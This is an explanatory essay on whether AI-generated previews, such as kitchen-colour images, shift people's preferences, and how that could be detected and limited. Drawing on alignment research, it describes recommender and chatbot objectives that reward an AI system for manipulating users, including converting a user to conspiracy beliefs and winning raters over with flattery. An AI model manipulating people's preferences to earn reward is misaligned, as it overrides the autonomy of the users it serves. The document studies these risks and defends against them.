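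The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that love can transform people little by little, through steps such as a coffee or a dinner that would not transform anyone by themselves. A new cabinet colour won't change anyone's core preferences either, but years of following suggestions about clothes, rooms and faces could perhaps add up in the same way. If they did, people might never have had a moment to ask themselves Paul's question.

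### Conditions for acceptable influence

A defender of previews can draw four conditions from these accounts. People should know how the tool chooses what to show, have an easy way to see a wider range, be able to go back, and approve of their new preference on reflection.

Telling people about an influence lets them approve or disapprove of it. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that regulators should normally respect people's choices about their own lives, but only if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. A preview could include a note that it shows the most common styles and that many buyers choose others. Such a note would help people judge the influence, but it might not protect them from it, since warnings didn't stop opinions from shifting in the experiments with writing assistants.

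A button that shows the same room in ten colours makes it much easier to see a wider range of options than an empty text box does, although users are technically free to choose green with either.

Reversing a choice is easy while the kitchen is only a picture. It is expensive once the builder has installed the cabinets, and it may be impossible after surgery. A tool could save the user's early favourites and show them again just before the order, while the user can still easily change their mind.

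Approval can concern either the result or the way it came about. Pettigrew notes that people who want to direct their own lives may be glad of a choice but not that someone nudged them into it. A homeowner could love a white kitchen and still resent the tool for nudging them towards it, so it isn't enough to ask whether they are happy with the kitchen.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn similar conditions into constraints on how AI systems behave. They regard influence on preferences as natural and impossible to avoid, so they propose to govern it. For approval, they write a constraint of the form

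D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D measures how strongly the person, looking back, would have preferred some alternative that was readily available, and ε is the amount of such regret the designer will tolerate. Further constraints stop a system from adding to factual errors that affect what people want, and favour keeping people's options open when the system is unsure what they want. A system can satisfy the constraint on approval by converting people completely, since they will then look back with no regret and D will be zero. Kanwal and Tran also cap the total influence a system may have, and in a case like this the cap would have to provide most of the protection.

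### When the influence produces the approval

This weakness is the defence's main difficulty. Sunstein and Thaler proposed judging a nudge by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew spells this out as an imaginary interview after the nudge, in which the person has unlimited time to think, all the relevant evidence and no irrational biases. The nudge is acceptable if they would approve of it.

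Pettigrew describes someone who slightly prefers not to have children. The government nudges them into adopting a child, and they come to love the child so much that they can't imagine wanting any other life. They would pass the interview easily, and their reasoning contains no mistake. Yet the government has pushed them towards something they didn't want and changed their values so that they would be grateful for it.

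Later approval of a choice can be a bad reason to make it, even when nobody has manipulated anyone. Pettigrew adapts an example from Elizabeth Harman about Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high risk of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. The risk disappears if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will probably love the child and be glad she had that child rather than another, but this is no reason for her to conceive now.

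The view could be revised to require approval both before and after the nudge. This rules out the nudge towards adoption, but Pettigrew shows that it can still allow nudges that make people miserable. Suppose someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt, they will value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, so the requirement allows the nudge, even though it leaves them with a life they value at 12 instead of one they would have valued at 120.

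Pettigrew's own proposal is that people should choose on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. If the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter, adopting is worth

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

This is less than 120, so the nudge fails, as it should. But in the case of the happy parent, who values parenthood at 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, the same weights give

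¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

Staying childless is worth only 12, so Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge this person after all. This conclusion depends on the large number for later happiness, and any weight above one thirtieth on the future self would have been enough to reach it. If an influence makes people enthusiastic enough, their enthusiasm can therefore justify it. Pettigrew lets people ignore future selves whose values they find morally abhorrent, but few people would find a preference for white cabinets abhorrent.

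When people facing a life-changing choice would be content with whichever option they chose, the test may approve several options without picking one, as Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves*. They suggest that comparing people's welfare might settle the matter, though such different lives may be hard to measure on one scale.

### Training an AI when preferences can change

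An AI developer has to decide in advance whose judgement counts, because training needs a definite goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what follows from different answers.

They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a task in which a system acts step by step. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system is trained to act in the way that earns the highest total reward. The reward function represents what people want and normally stays fixed.

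Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add a variable θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a now affects both the state of the world s and the person, so the description has to give

the probability of (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁), given (sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each version of the person also has their own reward function, R_θ, and different versions can score the same step differently.

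In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. As he is now, Bob scores each step with conspiracy theories at −100 and each step without them at 10. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores them at 100. Suppose the developer rewards the system for satisfying Bob at each moment:

total reward = the sum over all steps t of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Over three steps, the system earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 by leaving Bob alone and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him. It does best by converting him, although nobody asked it to change his mind and he would have objected.

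According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time have roughly this goal, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training chatbots on human ratings is more like using a person's final judgement. Raters score an answer after reading it, so the training can reward flattery or anything else that wins them over. An image tool trained on ratings people gave after seeing its pictures would have a similar incentive to win them over.

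Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues study a simple setting where a person can change once and never change back. They prove that, over a long enough period, rewarding satisfaction at each moment favours the change if the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average. A short period removes this incentive but creates others. For example, only a system that ignores the future would choose clickbait, because it gets attention now but loses the user's trust later.

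They then compare eight notions of what it could mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences change:

| Notion | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can stop people from changing, or pursue a goal they have come to hate |
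| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on that course, and can still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present step only | Still allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone picks as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
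| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

Respecting a person's initial preferences can go badly wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate the life. A system that followed his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, instead requires the system to do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every version of the person. Such a system would never convert Bob, but it would not help him in any other way either.

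Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Because their examples are invented, they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would fail in real products. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

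Another of their examples shows why a better formula might not help. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. The possible actions, their effects and the scores are exactly the same as in Bob's case, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, so whatever explains the difference isn't in the numbers.

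### Earlier or later preferences

The kitchen example has the same structure. Suppose a homeowner values a green kitchen at 1.0 and a white one at 0.4. If a tool shows them a range of colours, their preferences stay the same and they get a green kitchen. If it shows them mostly white kitchens, they come to value white at 1.2, still value green at 1.0, and get a white kitchen.

| | By the earlier preferences | By the later preferences |
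|---|---|---|
| Range of colours, green kitchen | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mostly white, white kitchen | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Showing the range is better by the earlier preferences, 1.0 to 0.4, while showing mostly white is better by the later ones, 1.2 to 1.0. The homeowner ends up with the kitchen they like most at that point whichever tool they use, so they would say they were satisfied with either if asked afterwards.

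Training could easily favour the white pictures. Suppose a tool earns the user's current score for every picture it shows, and the first white picture changes the user's taste. Each green picture scores 1.0. The first white picture scores 0.4, and each later one scores 1.2. Showing only white pictures therefore earns the same total as showing only green ones after four pictures (4.0), and a higher total after five (5.2 compared with 5.0).

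Pettigrew's weights don't settle the question either. If the later self has weight w, the white kitchen is worth 0.4 × (1 − w) + 1.2 × w, which is more than the green one only if w is above 0.75. With equal weights, showing the range is better. But people spend a few months choosing a kitchen and perhaps twenty years living with it, and Pettigrew says a decision may need to give more weight to the selves it affects disproportionately. The later self could well deserve more than three quarters of the weight, so showing the white pictures would be better.

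Any such weighing assumes that the earlier and later numbers are on the same scale. We don't need this assumption to say that the earlier self prefers green and the later self prefers white, but we do need it to say that the white kitchen gives the later self more than the green one would have given the earlier self. Suppose that looking at so many similar pictures has halved the homeowner's enthusiasm for kitchens in general, so that a later score of 1.0 represents the same amount of liking as an earlier score of 0.5. The white kitchen then scores 0.6 on the earlier scale. The homeowner still prefers it to green, but likes it much less than they would have liked the green kitchen had they seen the range. No survey of people's satisfaction with their kitchens would detect this.

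The same numbers could also come from a homeowner who discovers a taste for white. The later score would then deserve more trust because the homeowner knows more when giving it, but not if the pictures merely made white familiar. Always favoring the earlier preferences would prevent people from learning, while always favoring the later ones would mean approving of any influence that succeeded in changing them.

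### What the two ethical views dispute

Critics and defenders of this kind of influence agree about many practical matters. Both can condemn a cabinet maker who secretly rigs a preview tool, and both have reason to want tools that come with an explanation of how they work and make other colours easy to find. Dworkin's condition of independent reflection even requires defenders to consider some of the history of how a preference was formed.

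They disagree about a homeowner who came to like white because a tool showed little else. The homeowner later learns exactly how that happened, compares white with every other colour, has plenty of time to think, and still prefers white. Someone who had seen the full range from the start might have ended up with the same preference and the same attitude to it.

Frankfurt holds that autonomy depends on a person's present relation to a preference. On that view, these two people are equally autonomous, and the first has a taste with an accidental cause. They may differ if autonomy depends on the preference's history. On Christman's account, for example, it would count against the first homeowner's preference if they would have resisted the narrow pictures had they been paying attention at the time, however happy they are with the preference now.

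## How preference change caused by previews could be detected

A company that runs a preview tool can record every set of pictures it shows and which ones people pick. But like purchase records, these records can't show by themselves whether people's tastes changed. If every picture is white, for example, all users pick white whatever colour they prefer, so the records contain no information about their taste in colour. Detecting a change in preferences requires either an experiment or strong assumptions about how people choose.

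### Why records and self-reports are not enough

Records of people's choices can mislead even when the options vary. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, give an example in which a quarter of the population are cat people, who pick a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who pick a dog 75% of the time. Some people choose between a cat and a dog, while others are also offered a fish, which doesn't affect anyone's choice. But three quarters of the cat people see the set without the fish, and three quarters of the dog people see the set with it. The records therefore show people picking a dog 50% of the time without the fish and 70% of the time with it, which wrongly suggests that offering a fish makes people more likely to pick a dog. If everyone saw the same set, 62.5% would pick a dog, with or without the fish.

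Recommender systems are an extreme case of this problem, because they select items to suit each user. In hotel-booking data, many people saw hotels that already matched their preferences and picked the cheapest, which made price look more important than it was. Similarly, a preview tool might guess a user's favourite colour and show four kitchens in that colour. The user would then pick the one with the best handles, and it would look from the records as if people cared about handles and not colour.

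Researchers can correct the error if they know what determined each person's set. Tomlinson and colleagues weight each choice by 1 divided by the probability that the person would see that set. Among people who saw no fish, each cat person counts 4/3 times and each dog person 4 times, which brings the share picking a dog back to 62.5%. But if a tool never shows green kitchens to some users, their probability of seeing a set that includes one is zero, and no weight can replace the missing choices. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a choice that depends entirely on which options were in the set gives no information about preferences. Even a perfect estimate of what people like today would not show what they would have liked without the tool.

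Asking users what influenced them is also unreliable. In the autocomplete experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al.), most participants were unaware that the AI had influenced them.

People can misjudge their reasons even when nobody is steering them. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of situations that called for an email and asked which email they would rather have an AI draft. People tended to pick the emails that would take more effort to write, and urgency made no measurable difference overall. Yet when they ranked four possible reasons afterwards, urgency came first on average. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they gave while choosing and in 66% of their comments at the end. The study was small, and urgency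 only narrowly beat effort in the rankings. But a homeowner could similarly believe that resale value decided a choice when the pictures did.

### An experiment with three groups

An experiment can avoid both problems by controlling what people see and measuring what they like without any AI. It could work as follows.

1. **Measure preferences without AI.** Participants compare pairs of photographs from a fixed set that shows the same room in ten colours. The researchers tell them that all the kitchens cost the same and would suit the room. Each person repeats a few comparisons, so the researchers can see how much answers vary by chance.
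2. **Assign people to groups at random.** One group plans a kitchen without previews. Another uses a model's typical previews, perhaps eight white kitchens out of ten. The last uses range-preserving previews, in which each colour appears about as often as people favoured it in the first measurement. Both preview groups see the same number of pictures, of equal quality.
3. **Have everyone pick a design.** This includes the people without previews, who might describe or sketch theirs.
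4. **Measure preferences again without AI.** The researchers do this immediately and again several weeks later, with new photographs of the same ten colours, including any that the previews left out.

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Before and after, without previews | Change that happens anyway |
| Typical previews and no previews | The whole effect of typical previews |
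| Range-preserving previews and no previews | The effect of seeing a varied set of previews |
| Typical and range-preserving previews | The effect of a narrower range |
| Immediately after and weeks later | How much of the effect lasts |

The group without previews is necessary because judgements can change with practice alone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged faces 150 times before they saw any of the AI's answers. Their small initial bias disappeared as they went on. If they had seen the AI's answers after only a few judgements, researchers might have attributed this change to the AI.

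The first measurement may also influence people. Kanwal and Tran describe asking about preferences as an intervention. A question about ten colours, for example, could make a homeowner consider green for the first time. This wouldn't bias the comparison between groups, but it might make typical previews less influential than they are in ordinary use. To check, the researchers could skip the first measurement for a random half of each group.

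Participants in every group have to pick a design because choosing something can make people like it more. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people believed they were choosing between options they had not actually seen. They later rated the "chosen" options higher, but only if they thought they had made the choice themselves, not a computer. If only the preview groups picked a design, the researchers might mistake this effect for an effect of the pictures.

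Choosing can also make preferences appear to change when they have not. Suppose someone rates a white kitchen and a wood one 7 out of 10 but slightly prefers white. If they pick white and then rate both again, white will probably score higher than wood, as if picking it had made them like it more, although the first ratings were just imprecise. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* reviews this problem. One remedy is to have people choose without knowing what the options are, so that the choice cannot reflect their taste. For previews, random assignment solves the problem as long as researchers compare whole groups, rather than people who picked white with those who did not.

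### What the numbers would mean

Suppose white is the most common favourite among the ten colours, chosen by 30% of each group in the first measurement. Afterwards, its share is 42% in the group that saw typical previews and 34% in the group that saw none. White gained 12 points in the first group and 4 in the second, so typical previews caused a shift of 8 points. If its share is 36% in the group that saw range-preserving previews, then 2 of the 8 points come from seeing previews at all and 6 from the narrower range of typical previews.

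The 8 points are a net figure. Perhaps 8 people in 100 switched to white because of the previews, or 15 switched to white and 7 switched away from it. Researchers can't identify these people from the experiment, because nobody can observe what a particular homeowner would have preferred without the previews. To find out whether a group's preferences have become more alike, researchers would calculate how often two of its members have the same favourite. To measure effects that spread through other people's kitchens, they would need a larger experiment that assigned whole towns to different tools.

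The 28-day trial by Shi and colleagues had several parts of this design, but every participant used ChatGPT, so the differences between groups show the effect of the topic, not of using AI.

It is important to measure preferences again after the previews are gone, because people often adjust to a new tool only temporarily. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) also calls for studies that follow people over time and distinguish their behaviour from their preferences and values. A single exposure can have a later effect. In *The Effects of Nudges*, one encounter with a default option influenced later choices that had no default, apparently by changing people's attitudes, though the researchers want others to replicate the result.

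The experiment would need many participants. To compare the average scores of two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. Detecting a difference of 0.2, about the size of the opinion shifts that Jakesch and colleagues found, requires about 390 people per group. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many people.

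Several things can change the requirement:

- **A yes-or-no measure.** If the researchers recorded only whether white was each person's favourite, they would need about 570 people per group to detect a difference between 34% and 42%.
- **The first measurement.** If people's first and later scores had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first scores would reduce 390 to about 200.
- **Dropouts.** If people dropped out at the same rate as in the 28-day trial, researchers would have to recruit about 1,000 people to end up with 390.
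- **Rare tastes.** If 5% of people lean toward green, a group would need 7,800 members to include 390 of them. Researchers who want to know what happens to minority tastes would have to recruit people who have them.

### Estimating changes from existing records

Companies change their models often, and running a large experiment on every version would be slow. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict, before anyone used a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

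They begin by assuming a rule for how people choose. If u is the list of a person's preferences and x is the list of an item's features, the probability of picking x is proportional to

(share of x in the set) × exp(β × x·u)

The number β measures how consistently users choose the options they prefer. A neural network estimates each user's current preferences from records of what users saw and picked, and the choice rule turns each estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the records.

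The trained network can simulate how users would interact with the new recommender. At each step, the recommender offers a set of items, the simulated user picks one, and the network updates its estimate of the user's preferences. Because past recommenders have influenced real users, the researchers also describe a second network that works backwards from the records to estimate each person's initial preferences.

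The simulated preferences need something to be compared with. Ideally, this would be how a person's preferences would develop if they could see and consider everything available. As a practical substitute, Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that offers items at random, and call the changes that occur under it "natural preference shifts". They measure the distance between the two courses as

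D = the sum over all steps t of the average of (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ′)

Here xₜ is the item the person picks with the new recommender, uₜ represents their preferences at that point, and uₜ′ represents the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The distance is large if people pick things they would not otherwise have valued.

For example, someone picks a white kitchen three times, and their liking for white is 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8. If they had seen random pictures, it would have stayed at 0.5. The distance is the sum of the three differences, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6.

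This formula counts only the items people pick. If a tool reduced someone's liking for green from 0.8 to 0.3 while their liking for white stayed at 0.5, they would now pick white, but the distance would be zero because their liking for white had not changed. The formula would therefore miss the loss of a minority taste. The researchers say other measures could easily replace it.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because real people's preferences can't be observed directly. The training data came from 7,500 simulated users who made ten choices each. The researchers made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, so that a recommender could gain by changing users' preferences. They compared three recommenders. The first maximized engagement at each step, and the second maximized it over time. The third was a version of the second that also earned credit for items users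 would have valued under their initial and natural preferences. The table shows the total value of the items users picked. The last column is the second column minus the fourth.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
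| Long-term with extra credit | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by changing people's preferences so that they made choices their original selves would have got nothing from. The extra credit nearly eliminated this effect but reduced engagement by about 30%.

These distances use the simulated users' true preferences, which a company would not have. When the researchers used the trained network's estimates instead, the distance fell from 8.58 to 3.53 for the long-term recommender and rose from 0.71 to 1.54 for the version with extra credit. The method still ranked the two correctly, but it underestimated the larger shift by more than half. It may therefore be better for choosing between two versions of a tool than for measuring how much either one changes people.

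The estimates also depend on the assumed choice rule. Suppose a user who sees one white and one green kitchen picks white 73% of the time in January and 88% of the time in June. If the rule's sharpness is 1 in both months, their preference for white has doubled. But if the sharpness doubled, because they now look at the pictures more carefully, their preference hasn't changed. Carroll and colleagues found that their method still worked fairly well with one incorrect rule, and that a wrong rule often predicts choices less accurately, which can reveal the mistake. Predictive accuracy wouldn't reveal it in this example, because both rules predict the same choices.

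With image models, researchers must also decide what "random" means before they can begin the comparison. A random recommender can draw evenly from a catalogue, but a generator has no list of all possible kitchens. Choosing colours with equal probability would show far more green than people want, while sampling the training photographs at random would reproduce whatever slant they have.

### Setting a limit on influence

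Kanwal and Tran turn such a comparison into a limit, which they call bounded influence. At each step t, they measure the gap between the preferences people would be expected to have with a system and those they would be expected to have under a baseline policy:

Δ(t) = the distance between expected preferences with the system and under the baseline

The system must then satisfy two conditions:

the sum of Δ(t) over all steps ≤ B

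Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is the total budget for influence and δ is the cap on each step. If the average liking for white would stay at 0.50 under the baseline but rises to 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60 with a preview tool, the gaps are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. The tool stays within a cap of δ = 0.10 at every step, but the gaps add up to 0.25, which exceeds a budget of B = 0.20.

Because the budget adds up gaps over time, a small shift that lasts can use more of it than a large one that fades quickly. The cap is supposed to limit how fast preferences change, but it actually limits the size of the gap, so a tool could create the full gap of 0.10 in a single session. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

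Averages could also hide the change that worries critics of previews most. Suppose half of a tool's users like only white and half like only green, and the tool leads all of them to like both equally. Everyone's taste has changed and the differences between people have disappeared, but the average is the same. A company would have to apply the limit to each user separately to detect this.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that when preferences aren't directly observable, researchers can compare what people choose in a fixed situation. The ten-colour test in the experiment would do this and could provide the numbers for the limit, but it wouldn't show which baseline to use. Suppose 42% of people favour white after using the tool, compared with 34% after planning without previews, 36% after range-preserving previews and 40% after reading kitchen magazines. The tool's influence is then 8, 6 or 2 points,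 so it would be within a 5-point limit only if magazines were the baseline.

The choice of baseline is partly ethical. Using magazines as the baseline treats their influence as acceptable and counts only additional influence against the tool, while using no previews as the baseline counts any influence against it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when people are already on a harmful course, such as an addiction, because a system that helped them leave it would use up its budget.

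### Audits from outside the company

Outsiders can check the range of a model's pictures without any user's data. An auditor could request hundreds of pictures of kitchens in many wordings, count the colours, and compare the result with a survey of what people in a given country want. If 5% of people want green and none of 100 pictures is green, the auditor can be fairly confident that the model shows too little of it, because a model that drew green 5% of the time would produce 100 pictures with no green less than once in 150 tries. The auditor would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model.

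Such an audit tests only the first step in the argument, that the options are narrow. It can't show what users asked for next, what they chose or whether they liked it. Personalization makes it even less informative, because a tool could show a wide range across all its users but only one colour to each. Auditors could create test accounts with different histories, but these would only approximate real people's experience.

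The companies have the records of what real people saw. Bengio and colleagues say that limited access to such data hinders independent research on how AI affects people's autonomy, and that the lack of long-term evidence makes it hard to tell temporary adjustments from lasting changes. Shi and colleagues could study people's conversations because OpenAI worked with them. They found that participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end of the month, even after adjusting for what they had chosen at the start. But nobody randomly assigned how much validation people received, so those who were warming to the AI may have confided in it more and so received more validation.

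Even a company with complete records has no measurement of its users' preferences without AI, so it would also have to survey them. Outside researchers could instead recruit their own participants and ask permission to record their sessions. They would have fewer participants but wouldn't need the company's approval to publish.

### Whether people keep the preference once they know

People may still be glad of a shift of 8 points. To test this, researchers could tell the people who saw typical previews, after the last measurement, that the pictures were mostly white because the model favours common styles, and that people who saw no previews chose white less often. They would then show everyone the full range of colours, give them time to compare, and measure their preferences again a few days later.

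Suppose the effect has lasted until then, and white now falls from 42% to 35% among people who saw typical previews but stays at 34% among those who saw none. The gap has shrunk from eight points to one, which suggests that most of the change depended on people not knowing how it happened or not having seen the alternatives. To separate these causes, the researchers could give some people only the explanation and others only the wider range. If the wider range alone brings white back down, the main problem was the missing options.

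A preference that survives an explanation of what influenced it is harder to interpret, because such explanations often fail to weaken the influence. *Defaults at Work* reports several studies in which telling people about a nudge did not significantly reduce its effect. According to *Nudgeability*, most of these studies used default options, which people may interpret as recommendations from an expert. In one set of experiments, a default choice of courses worked better when students knew that the university administration had set it. Homeowners who learn that a model favours white may likewise take this as advice.

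People may also notice an influence without resisting it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on a tool that warns people about manipulative patterns in conversations with AI, therefore measured separately whether participants recognized the patterns and how often they chose what the AI was steering them toward. A study of previews could do the same by asking people whether their set of previews was narrow and then checking whether they still prefer white.

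The reasons people give for keeping a preference aren't conclusive evidence either. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people which of two faces was more attractive and then secretly swapped the photographs. Some participants explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. A homeowner could similarly give fluent reasons for choosing a white kitchen they hadn't wanted.

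Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking people whom the previews haven't influenced. Before showing the wider range to the group without previews, they could describe the tool and ask whether people would object to it changing their taste in this way. Philosophers who think the history of a preference matters would give these answers more weight than philosophers who care only about a person's present attitude. If 60% of the group without previews would want to see more colours first, but only 20% of the people who came to like white say the same, the previews have probably produced some of the approval too.
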